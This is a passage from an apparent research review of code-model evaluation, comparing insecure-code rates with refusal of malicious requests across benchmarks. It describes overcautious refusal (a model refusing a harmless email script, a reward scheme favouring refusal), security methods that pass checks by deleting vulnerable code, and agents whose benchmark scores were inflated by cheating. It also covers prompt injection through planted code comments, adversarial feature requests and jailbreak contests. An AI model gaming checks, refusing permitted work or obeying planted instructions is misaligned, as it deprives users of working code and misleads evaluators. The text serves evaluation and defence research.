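To find out why, the researchers read 183 programs that DeepSeek-Coder had written with one of the methods applied. The analysers considered all of them secure, but none worked, although the untreated model had solved the same tasks. In 143 of them (78%), the method had simply removed the code connected with the vulnerability. The share was 60% for SafeCoder and 92% for PromSec. Another 17 programs were junk, such as the word "task" over and over, or unrelated to the request. In one example of removed code, the task was to create some text files in a folder and write a random digit into each. The untreated model's program worked but didn't check the folder's name, so an attacker could have made it write elsewhere. With CodeGuard+, the program contained little more than the import lines and the function's header.

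Both audits cover methods from 2023 and 2024, applied to models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the best methods available now. They are much better evidence about measurement, because they give strong reason to distrust any claimed security gain when the same code was not also tested for functionality.

### Rates in late 2026

The most thorough recent test is the Last Secure Code Benchmark, or LSCBench, which Wu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba published in October 2026. It is built from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records of flaws in real software and 35 based on flaws that security experts had encountered at their own companies. The benchmark turns each vulnerability into three tasks, in which an agent writes a missing function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The prompt describes in detail what the code should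 do but never mentions security. The agent can build and run the project but has no internet access and can't see the tests.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the test on four of the six models with one sentence added to the prompt, asking for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working | Secure and working | Vulnerable share of working code | Secure and working, with the added sentence |
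|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% | not tested |

The fourth column is the closest to an insecure-code rate. By that measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's working code is about as secure as Qwen3.8-Max's, so its low secure-and-working rate comes from code that doesn't work. Kimi-K3 produces the most working code, but that code is the least secure.

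One task was to rewrite a Java class that imports settings from YAML files. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code read the files with the library's default loader, which lets a malicious file create objects on the server, the same kind of mistake as calling `yaml.load` in Python. It failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader and passed all the functional and security tests.

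The models did best on memory errors such as reading past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts were secure and working. For SQL injection, an old and well-documented weakness, the figure was only 19.4%. It was close to zero for weaknesses that depend on a policy the prompt doesn't state, such as which data a page may reveal (0.7%) or which addresses a server may contact on a user's behalf (2.4%). In one task, the secure version read only files inside a particular folder, but the prompt didn't mention this restriction, and all six models wrote code that would read any file on the server. Such failures matter in practice because real users often leave out these rules, although some developers might blame the specification.

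Every LSCBench task is built around a known vulnerability, and for the public tasks Wu and colleagues favoured cases with complicated fixes in large projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since. The rates therefore don't mean that three quarters of the code from today's agents is vulnerable.

Tests with other tasks give very different results. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), also from October, tests Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. When the prompt asked only for working code, 94.2% of programs worked and 86.7% were both working and secure, so about 8% of the working programs were vulnerable. When the prompt also asked for security, the vulnerable share fell to about 1%, but only 88.8% of programs worked, and the share that were both working and secure rose only to 87.9%. The 8% and 72% figures are both for recent Anthropic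 models working in Claude Code, so the large difference between them must come largely from the tasks.

Static analysis gives figures in between. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 short requests in plain English. CodeQL and Bandit found nothing wrong with 54.4% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, 46.9% from Sonnet 4.6, 34.8% from Sonnet 5 and 30.6% from Haiku 4.5. Surikov chose requests that tend to produce weaknesses the two analysers can detect, and didn't test whether the programs worked. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the four models than for estimating how often they write insecure code.

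Endor Labs, which sells security software, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes that allows a rough comparison over time. In its *AI code security benchmark*, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 produced working code 45.3% of the time and code that was both working and secure 6.1% of the time. With Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, the figures were 73.7% and 14.5%. The vulnerable share of the working code therefore fell only from about 87% to 80%, and most of the improvement came from code working more often.

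Memorization can raise or lower these scores. The tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fixes. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* describes how cheating and scoring errors inflated some agents' results, which the company then corrected. But Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory, which lowers a score.

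Asking for security seems to help more than it used to. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that were both secure and working rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In LSCBench, one general sentence asking for security added between 15 and 22 points for three of the four models. The tests aren't strictly comparable, partly because Zhao and colleagues' main test already included a general security reminder.

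The surrounding code also affects the result. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, with no mention of security in the prompt. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The models' code passed if the project built and an input known to trigger the vulnerability didn't crash it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five models, and the smallest was 25.

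The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, where agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both secure and working by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. This suggests that agents copy insecure code mainly when the task makes them rely on it, as most work on an existing project does. In the C and C++ projects, a general request to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate to 100% with secure code nearby, but only to 68% with insecure code.

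## Which requests fall between the two?

Refusal tests mostly use requests that state a bad purpose, and tests for insecure code use requests for ordinary software. Some requests fit neither description. A user may ask for a vulnerability by name, or for ordinary software under conditions that make a vulnerability likely. An attacker may also influence the code without talking to the model.

### Open requests for vulnerable code

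People often have good reasons to want vulnerable code. A teacher may need a login page with an injection flaw for students to find, but a saboteur could send the same request. The makers of a static analyser need programs with known flaws to check that it catches them. Liu and colleagues needed thousands of flawed programs to train their model, PurpCode, to write safer code. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 19,284 candidates, and an analyser confirmed flaws in 2,485.

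Writing deliberately insecure code counts as malicious-request compliance if the user is a saboteur, but refusing to write it for a teacher is a false refusal. A good reply to a plausible teaching request would be a short, clearly labelled example with the corrected version next to it. A request to slip a flaw into a project that other people use deserves much more suspicion.

Existing tests would penalise even a labelled example of vulnerable code, because a static analyser flags the flaw whether or not the user wanted it. PurpCode's training rules forbid vulnerable code even in teaching examples and in parts of a program that never run, and they include a warning to the model that analysers will check every snippet. This ban makes replies easier to grade but makes the model less useful to teachers.

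Bosnak, Moslemi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Vulnerability Generation with LLMs*, tested how three open models with about 7 billion parameters respond to such requests. They built 2,040 prompts from a template that asks for a C program with a deliberate flaw, such as a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data). The prompts varied the flaw, the application and the person asking, who could be a student or one of four kinds of professional. Some named the flaw directly, and others only described the insecure behaviour. Google's Gemini 1.5 wrote another 1,250 prompts based on existing vulnerable programs. A reply counted as correct if it compiled and an analyser found the requested type of flaw. The study's counts give these shares of all prompts:

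| Model | Correct on template prompts | Correct on prompts based on vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47.2% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.2% | 25.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% | 9.7% |

The study's best-known figures, such as 98.6% for Gemma on buffer overflows, are much higher because they leave out programs that didn't compile or had no detectable flaw. Bosnak and colleagues describe Qwen2 as the most reliable of the three models, although by their own counts Gemma did better on the template prompts.

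These figures don't measure how often the models refused, because the study doesn't count refusals separately and many of the failures came from a lack of skill. For example, when the template was for a program that uses memory after releasing it, the models often produced one with a different, simpler memory error.

Bosnak and colleagues conclude that models are more helpful to professionals than to students, and suggest that safety training overlooks misuse when it looks like professional work. The evidence for this is weak. On the template prompts, 73.8% of Qwen2's flawed programs for students had the requested flaw, compared with 71.6% for penetration testers, and Mistral's share was higher for students than for three of the four professions. Describing the flaw instead of naming it also had an inconsistent effect, raising this share by 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points on the template prompts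 but lowering it by 6.2 to 13.3 points on the others.

Some of Gemini's prompts do not request vulnerable code. One is written as a student's request for a C program that can handle long signals efficiently. An overflow in the reply should count toward the insecure-code rate, but the study counts it as giving the user what they asked for.

Refusals of open requests can also vary widely between similar models. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to add SQL injection vulnerabilities to safe programs, to produce training data for vulnerability detectors. The largest model refused every time, the middle one refused 73% of the time for programs from one source and 5% for programs from another, and the smallest almost never refused.

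### An email script without security

PurpCode also refuses a milder request, for a Python script that connects to a mail server, sends an email and reports whether delivery succeeded. The request ends with an instruction not to consider security measures, and the model replies that it can't help with code that intentionally leaves them out.

Sending an email is harmless, and the user may only want a short script to try on their own machine. The model could write the script with an encrypted connection, which takes very little extra code, and explain that without encryption someone else on the network might be able to read the password. A user whose server doesn't support encryption could ask for a version without it.

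A model shouldn't silently add security that the user explicitly asked it to leave out, because that would both disobey and mislead the user. This isn't a good reason to refuse the request, though, since the model can list the additions in its response.

Liu and colleagues' rules for PurpCode support both refusing and helping with these requests. They tell the model to refuse at once if a request explicitly asks for vulnerable code, but also to help with the safe part of a request that is only partly unsafe. The training reward is 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. If a model's code has a probability *p* of passing the analyser, the average reward for writing it is *p*, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever *p* is below 0.8. Separate rewards for solving ordinary programming tasks and answering security questions counter this incentive to refuse.

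Existing tests disagree about the refusal. It would pass CyberSecEval's insecure-code test but lower the secure-and-working rate.

### Innocent requests that return an attacker's code

In the cryptocurrency theft described earlier, the user made an innocent request and the resulting script sent their wallet key to a thief. To look for similar cases, Chen and colleagues had three models write ordinary-looking coding requests based on known scam pages. Four models from 2024 answered these requests, and about 4.2% of their programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services flagged as malicious. The rates were far higher for the seven models from 2025, but those models faced a stress test of specially chosen prompts. The 4.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday programming either, because every request was based on a scam page.

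A good reply to the user in the theft would have said that pump.fun has no official trading interface, and would not have sent a private key to any website. In about a quarter of the stress test's prompts (342 of 1,377), the user names a scam address or domain, so the model should warn the user before doing anything else.

Refusal tests are poorly suited to these prompts, which make up about a fifth of the code prompts in Young and Moody's bank. A model that refused all the other code prompts and answered these with safe code would have a refusal rate of only 79.5%, and could raise that rate only by refusing honest users.

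Refusing prompts also lowers a model's rate on Chen and colleagues' own measure, the share of all prompts that lead to a malicious address. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 12.9%, but refused 40% of the prompts. GPT-5's rate was 22.0%. Among completed replies, the rates were 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24.7% for GPT-5, which is not a statistically significant difference.

General safety filters catch few of these addresses. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the prompts, which is reasonable since they are innocent, but it also caught less than 1% of the malicious code. Llama Guard 3, a similar filter from Meta, caught about 8%. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check every address lowered its rate from 50.0% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking more directly, by looking up every address in the code with a detection service before the user sees the code.

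### Instructions planted by someone else

Coding assistants read a lot of text that the user didn't write, including libraries, forum snippets and comments in shared files. An attacker can put an instruction in that text, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on 700 small web programs, each with a comment calling for something insecure. The models wrote code with a weakness of at least medium severity in 77% to 92% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% on 700 ordinary Python tasks.

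The comments probably explain only part of this difference. All the programs with planted comments handle input from web users, whereas most of the ordinary tasks offer few opportunities for a vulnerability. The prompt also told the models to complete whatever the comments marked, so a model that did this was following the user's request as well as the attacker's. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the more realistic situation, in which the developer's harmless request and the attacker's instruction are clearly separate. They also didn't test the leading commercial models, which have had more safety training.

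A good reply would complete the program securely and tell the developer about the comment. Refusing the whole task would be safer than obeying the comment, but anyone who can edit a comment could then stop the developer's work.

When an attacker gets a code model to add a flaw to a developer's code, the flaw belongs in the insecure-code rate because the developer means no harm. But it also resembles compliance with a malicious request, because the attacker asked for it. Standard tests of either property rarely cover this case, since refusal tests usually put the malicious request in the user's own message and tests for insecure code usually involve no attacker.

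Munir and colleagues argue that models also need to be able to follow the developer's instructions while treating text from elsewhere only as information. They also conclude that refusal scores can't identify a clearly safer model among the ten, because all ten complied at similar rates. This goes beyond their evidence, since they inferred compliance from vulnerable code and didn't run a separate refusal test. In one example they give, a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a direct request for insecure code but wrote it when the same aim appeared in a comment.

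### Requests for simplicity or speed

A developer can also make a reasonable request that happens to make insecure code more attractive. *Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 75 tasks and four models, including GPT-5.2-chat and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was tested only on the tasks it had first solved with secure, working code, which left 37 to 55 tasks per model.

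Another model then identified advantages an insecure solution would have, such as shorter code, and wrote an extra requirement that favoured that solution. A judge model rejected requirements that explicitly called for insecure code. Each round tried all three kinds of requirement in the table below, and if any kind failed, the search ran another round, up to three in total. An attempt succeeded if the new program worked but failed a security check that the original had passed.

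| Extra requirement | Example, for a program that looks up students in an XML file | Secure solutions that became vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| A new feature | An option to search for part of a name | 82–86% |
| Simplicity, speed or another practical limit | Code that non-specialist auditors can follow | 56–61% |
| Usability at the expense of security | Letting trusted users write their own search logic | 92–98% |

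In the example, Gemini's original program kept the names separate from the query, as the parameterised query for the login page does. With each of the three requirements, Gemini's program instead pasted the names into the query, which allowed injection.

A request that adds a feature or demands simplicity is still benign and still has a secure solution, so failures on it clearly belong in the insecure-code rate. Existing functional and security tests can score these failures, and Li and colleagues took their tasks from existing benchmarks. A request to let users write their own search logic is different because it conflicts with the original security goal. A good reply would explain the risk and ask how far the developer trusts those users. The 92–98% figure therefore partly measures how readily models do what the developer asks.

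These rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary request for simplicity causes a vulnerability. The search looked for wording that would make a particular model fail, and the model might have failed some tasks after any change to the prompt, even though it had solved them securely once. For new features, the search's average success rate was 51% after one round and 84% after all three. Requirements for simplicity or speed that had worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on the other models only 5% to 16% of the time.

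Li and colleagues present their method as an attack, in which an outsider submits a feature request and a developer passes it on to the model. The developer could just as easily have written the request. When it asks for a new feature or simpler code, the best reply is the same whoever wrote it, so the model doesn't need to know.

### Do these cases call for a third category?

Scam addresses and planted instructions make the best case for a category between the two. In both, an attacker gets the model's help through a user who means no harm. To prevent this, the model has to judge which sources and instructions to trust. Refusing malicious users doesn't help, and knowing how to avoid every weakness in the CWE catalogue isn't enough. A model could do well on standard tests of both properties and still send a user's wallet key to an attacker.

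On the other hand, the definitions of the two properties cover more than the current tests do. A developer's request is still benign if someone has tampered with the files around it, so evaluators could add planted comments to their tasks and count the resulting flaws in the insecure-code rate. They could do the same with demands for simplicity. Insecure code has many causes, including insecure code elsewhere in the project, and giving each cause its own category would soon become unmanageable.

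This answer works for usability requirements and for planted instructions that lead to ordinary vulnerabilities. It doesn't work for scam addresses, because a script that sends a key to a thief may work exactly as the scammer designed it, with no weakness in the usual sense. A planted instruction could produce the same kind of script. The two properties are still distinct, but they don't cover every way a code model can cause harm. A narrow third category could cover code that serves an attacker in response to a benign request. Evaluators should report scam addresses and planted instructions separately within it, because the remedies differ. Checking addresses helps with scam addresses, while handling planted instructions requires the model to keep track of who wrote what.

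Requests that openly ask for vulnerable code need a clear purpose but no separate category. When the purpose is unclear, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the model should help. Evaluators should leave these prompts out of both the malicious-compliance rate and the insecure-code rate, and report how often each model refuses, writes the flaw or offers a secure version.

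## Do models that refuse malware also write safer code?

Results since the first tests in 2023 mostly don't support a link between refusing malicious requests and writing safer code, though few studies have covered enough models to say much either way. In those first tests, models that helped attackers more also tended to write more insecure code, which suggested a link. Such a link would help people choose a code model, because a good score on one test would be some evidence of a good score on the other.

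### The seven models of 2023

In Bhatt and colleagues' tests, models that were better at coding wrote more insecure code and also complied more often with attack requests. Models also tended to do worse on security in the programming languages they handled best.

This pattern is fairly loose. Bhatt and colleagues judged coding ability by a quality score in one test and by whether the model belonged to a code-specialised family in the other, and they didn't compare the two failures directly. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which they describe as the most capable coding model they tested, is also an exception. It passed 75% of the insecure-code tests, slightly better than the average of about 70%.

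*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern within Meta's Llama 3 family. Larger models wrote more insecure code, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, also complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to misuse a code interpreter, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Two possible common causes

Greater coding ability could raise the rates of both insecure code and compliance with malicious requests, without either failure affecting the other. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that models that are better at coding may learn more insecure habits from their training data and also be better able to build what an attacker asks for.

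Lighter safety training is the other possible explanation. It directly increases compliance with malicious requests. Its effect on insecure code is less obvious, but refusals count as passes on CyberSecEval's insecure-code test, so a model that refuses less often has more chances to fail.

Some invented numbers show how much a common cause can explain. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to 1 (they rise in step). Suppose that the insecure-code rate (x) and malicious-request compliance (y) have a correlation of 0.5 across a large group of models, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with coding ability (z). The partial correlation estimates what would remain among models of equal ability:

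r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

= (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.49) × (1 − 0.49))

= 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02

Ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is nearly all of the 0.5. The result depends heavily on the strength of those two links. If each were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.33, and ability would explain much less of the 0.5.

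A company choosing between finished models can use the raw correlation, whatever causes it. The partial correlation is more useful to a developer who hopes that training a model to refuse malware will also make its code safer, although even that correlation wouldn't prove that one property affects the other.

Nobody has published the correlations needed to do this calculation for the seven models, but some evidence suggests that ability is not the main cause of compliance. When Bhatt and colleagues tested a new group of models in 2024, the Code Llama family still complied more than the general models, but its largest member, CodeLlama-70b-Instruct, complied much less often, at a rate close to those of the best models. If ability mattered most, this model should have been among the most compliant. It also refused 70% of the borderline benign prompts, while several other models refused fewer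 than 15%, so Meta had probably trained it to be far more cautious.

### Compliance fell and insecure code didn't

Average compliance with CyberSecEval's attack requests fell from 52% in the first version to 28% in the second, four months later. Bhatt and colleagues attributed this to growing awareness in the industry, since models rarely refuse technical requests without specific safety training. But the two averages cover different models. The second group included Llama 3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, so the fall doesn't measure how much any one model improved.

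The second version kept the insecure-code test unchanged and gave no new results for it. Wan and colleagues ran it again for CyberSecEval 3 in 2024:

| Model | Insecure code when completing a program | Insecure code when following an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 30.55% | 38.57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.84% | 35.24% |

The average in 2023 was about 30%, so these two models were no better than their predecessors and somewhat worse at following instructions securely.

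In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode with five leading models from other developers. On CyberSecEval's instruction prompts, 28% to 36% of these models' results were insecure. The same models gave harmful help on 0.3% to 3.2% of CyberSecEval's attack requests.

Part of this further fall in compliance comes from a change of judge. Liu and colleagues replaced the original judge because they thought it was too strict and often flagged general explanations that an attacker couldn't act on. They also replaced the insecure-code detector with Amazon's CodeGuru and gave every model a system prompt about safety. The 2025 figures are therefore only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, only a very large measurement error could hide a fall in insecure code as steep as the fall in compliance.

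These trends count against both simple common-cause explanations. If ability were the main cause, both rates should have risen as models became much better at programming between 2023 and 2025, but compliance fell. If safety training reduced both failures, more of it should have lowered the insecure-code rate too. The simplest reading is that developers trained models to refuse malicious requests, but that this training did little for the security of ordinary code. The two rates could still be correlated among models released at the same time, since a trend in the averages doesn't show how individual models compare.

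In a more recent comparison, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but fewer of its first drafts passed Surikov's two analysers. This is an example of the two properties changing in opposite directions, but one pair of models and a small test are not evidence that they usually do.

### Five models tested on both in 2025

Liu and colleagues' comparison is unusually useful because it includes two pairs of tests for the same models. The first pair is CyberSecEval's instruction prompts and attack requests. The second uses 1,000 conversations from a competition run by Amazon, in which five university teams tried to get unsafe replies from code models. These conversations were all originally aimed at a small version of PurpCode. Liu and colleagues scored the replies both for secure code and for harmful help.

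The papers don't report correlations between the two properties, so I calculated the rank correlations below from their scores. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, and rank 1 is the best score. A positive value means that models that give safer replies also tend to write more secure code. In the table, d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Secure code, CyberSecEval | Safe replies, CyberSecEval | d² | Secure code, competition | Safe replies, competition | d² |
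|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 72.3% (1) | 98.1% (4) | 9 | 48.1% (4) | 95.5% (2) | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% (2) | 98.3% (3) | 1 | 50.1% (3) | 93.9% (4) | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% (3) | 99.7% (1) | 4 | 57.3% (1) | 91.8% (5) | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5% (4) | 96.8% (5) | 1 | 44.2% (5) | 95.0% (3) | 4 |
| o4-mini | 64.5% (5) | 99.6% (2) | 9 | 53.6% (2) | 96.4% (1) | 1 |
| **Sum** | | | **24** | | | **26** |

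The formula for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With five models, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. The CyberSecEval pair gives 1 − 144/120 = −0.2, and the competition pair gives 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

Both correlations are slightly negative, but they are weak evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The safe-reply scores on CyberSecEval also all fall between 96.8% and 99.7%, and the top two models, Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, differ by about one reply in 1,000. Liu and colleagues call this test saturated, meaning that nearly all models score close to the maximum and the differences between them are mostly noise. On secure code, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B are only 0.2 points apart, and if their ranks were swapped, the correlation for the CyberSecEval pair would be exactly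 0.

Including PurpCode-32B would change the competition correlation from −0.3 to about +0.26, because it came first on both measures. It doesn't belong in the comparison, since Liu and colleagues trained it to do well on both, but the size of the change shows how sensitive a correlation from five models is to adding one more.

Another problem is that two tests of the *same* property rank the models differently. The rank correlation is −0.2 between the two sets of secure-code scores and −0.3 between the two sets of safe-reply scores. Sonnet 4, for example, gave the most safe replies on CyberSecEval and the fewest in the competition. The competition involved several rounds of persuasion, so a different order is plausible. But if two tests of refusal don't rank these models alike, there is little reason to expect either to predict how securely they write code.

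A harder refusal test, such as RMCBench from Young and Moody's review, would at least spread the models out.

### SecCodePLT

*SECCODEPLT* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tests both properties by running the model's output instead of relying only on rules or a judge. For insecure code, it uses Python tasks covering 27 types of weakness. For attacks, it simulates a company network with a web server and a customer database, gives the model a goal and a command line, and checks whether the model's commands work.

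GPT-4o wrote the most secure code of the four models tested, with secure results on 52% to 57% of tasks. But on the two most dangerous kinds of attack task, it refused only 8% of requests to break into the network and 10% of requests to control an infected machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 94% and 90%. The two models succeeded about equally often on the less dangerous tasks, so the gap in refusals probably reflects willingness rather than skill.

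GPT-4o did well on secure code relative to its peers but badly on refusal. Claude has no matching result because Yang and colleagues didn't include it in the insecure-code test. They ran both tests only on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and two models are too few to establish a correlation because a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

A model can also look safe because it lacks skill. Yang and colleagues found that the three open models from their insecure-code test struggled even to follow the attack instructions, and they kept only Llama-3.1-70B, the most capable of the three.

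Larger models tended to write *more* secure code in SecCodePLT, the opposite of CyberSecEval's result. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to CyberSecEval's prompts. Using a language model as a judge, they estimated that only 68% of its Python prompts concerned a security-relevant situation, and that only 42% described the original code well enough for a model to reproduce its risky function. In the weak random numbers category, GPT-4o's code was almost always marked secure, but the code didn't generate any random numbers. Both percentages depend on the judge model's accuracy, and Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival benchmark. The random-number example is still a good reason to doubt that models that are better at coding generally write less secure code, which the ability explanation requires.

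### The largest table

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and published detailed scores for 42 of them. Its code-security score combines tests from CyberSecEval 3 and SecCodePLT. It has no separate score for malware requests. The nearest substitutes are "safety alignment" (harmful requests of many kinds) and "jailbreak robustness" (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). The jailbreak tests draw on AdvBench, where about a quarter of the prompts ask for code.

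By my calculation, code security has a rank correlation of 0.19 with safety alignment and 0.53 with jailbreak robustness across the 42 models. The correlation with jailbreak robustness is the best evidence for a link in any of these studies.

Much of the correlation between jailbreak robustness and code security comes from two developers' models. Five of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models score above 98 out of 100 on jailbreak robustness, and three of OpenAI's score between 87 and 92. All eight have above-average code security. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.52 with these models and 0.26 without them. For the remaining 34 models, 0.26 is too small to distinguish from zero. The drop shows how far the result depends on the training choices of two companies, but the lower figure isn't a better estimate, because the excluded scores are real data.

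General ability explains another part. Deniz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between code security and their hallucination score, which mainly measures whether a model's answers are accurate and faithful to the text it has been given. That suggests that more capable models do better on both. Among the 42 models, the hallucination score has a correlation of 0.78 with code security and 0.37 with jailbreak robustness, and the partial correlation formula gives

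(0.52 − 0.78 × 0.37) / √((1 − 0.78²) × (1 − 0.37²)) ≈ 0.40

Controlling for factual accuracy, a rough measure of ability, lowers the correlation from 0.52 to 0.40. Factual accuracy is a poor stand-in for programming skill, so a better measure might lower the correlation further. The more capable models here also have higher code-security scores, unlike the pattern that seemed to hold in 2023.

The choice of code-security test matters even more. Deniz and colleagues give separate results for 20 of the models, and the two tests rank these models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.43. GPT-4o comes third on CyberSecEval's tests, averaged over programming languages, and eighteenth on SecCodePLT's. The correlation with safety alignment then depends on which test is used:

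| Code-security test | Rank correlation with safety alignment, 20 models |
|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 3 | −0.25 |
| SecCodePLT | 0.45 |

Someone who saw only the first test's results would conclude that safer models write slightly worse code, but the second test's results support the opposite conclusion. The overall code-security score hides this disagreement by averaging the two tests.

These results are also about a year old. The table misleadingly labels GPT-5 mini as "GPT-5" and Claude Haiku 4.5 as "Claude-4.5", so its results are weak evidence about even the strongest models those developers had at the time.

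### How many models would be enough?

A standard approximation gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% significance level:

n ≈ (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is about 29. For a correlation of 0.3, which seems at least as plausible, n is about 85.

The 42 models in aiXamine would be enough for the first case if they were independent, as the formula assumes. But they come from fewer than ten developers, and several are versions of one developer's model retrained on another's output. Models from one family usually share training data, methods and safety policies, so a fifth Qwen3.5 model adds much less information than the first model from a new developer. The effective number of models is hard to calculate but is probably well below 29.

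A better study would test one or two models from each of as many developers as possible. It would use a refusal test that the models don't all pass, and measure security only on tasks where the code works. It should also publish each model's coding ability and its refusal rate on benign requests, so that readers can control for both. Even then, there may not be 29 developers whose models are independent and good enough at programming for a useful comparison. Retraining a single model and measuring its refusal of malicious requests and the security of its code before and after avoids this shortage, because the model is compared with itself.

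## Does training for one property change the other?

Two models from different companies can differ in size, design and training data, and any of these could explain why one refuses more malware requests or writes safer code. Comparing a model with an altered copy of itself removes most of these differences. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 4 31B with a public copy altered to refuse much less. Both versions usually gave usable answers to questions about finding and classifying vulnerabilities, so refusals weren't the main limit on their usefulness for that work. These results don't show how secure the code written by either version is, because a model that spots flaws in other people's programs can still put them in its own.

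An ideal experiment would use four copies of one model. The first would get no further training, the second would learn only to refuse malicious requests, the third only to write secure code, and the fourth both. If the third copy gave more help with attacks than the first, its training in secure coding must have been the cause.

A fifth copy, given extra training on ordinary code, would help show whether a change in refusals came from the security training or just from more training. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken refusals by itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found this, in some cases with harmless examples.

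### Training for secure code alone

Liu and colleagues came fairly close to this design when they compared PurpCode with two other training methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. All three started from the same general model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M. SafeCoder and ProSec train only for secure code, while PurpCode trains for both properties. No version of the model was trained only to refuse malicious requests, so the experiment can't show whether refusal training alone makes a model's code more secure.

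Higher is better in every row of the table. The competition rows use the conversations from Amazon's contest, and the borderline requests are CyberSecEval's benign prompts that resemble attacks.

| Measure | Original model | ProSec | SafeCoder | PurpCode, first stage | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 52.1% | 97.9% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
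| Secure code, competition | 47.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| Secure and working code, CWEval (Python) | 48.0% | 56.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Safe replies to attack requests, CyberSecEval | 99.1% | 82.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Safe replies, competition | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Borderline benign requests answered | 90.1% | 94.3% | 26.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Short programming problems solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 82.3% | 48.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

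ProSec is the clearest case of one property improving while the other got worse. Its secure-code score on CyberSecEval rose by almost 11 points and its programming ability didn't decline, but the share of 1,000 attack requests that got harmful replies rose from 0.9% to 17.5%.

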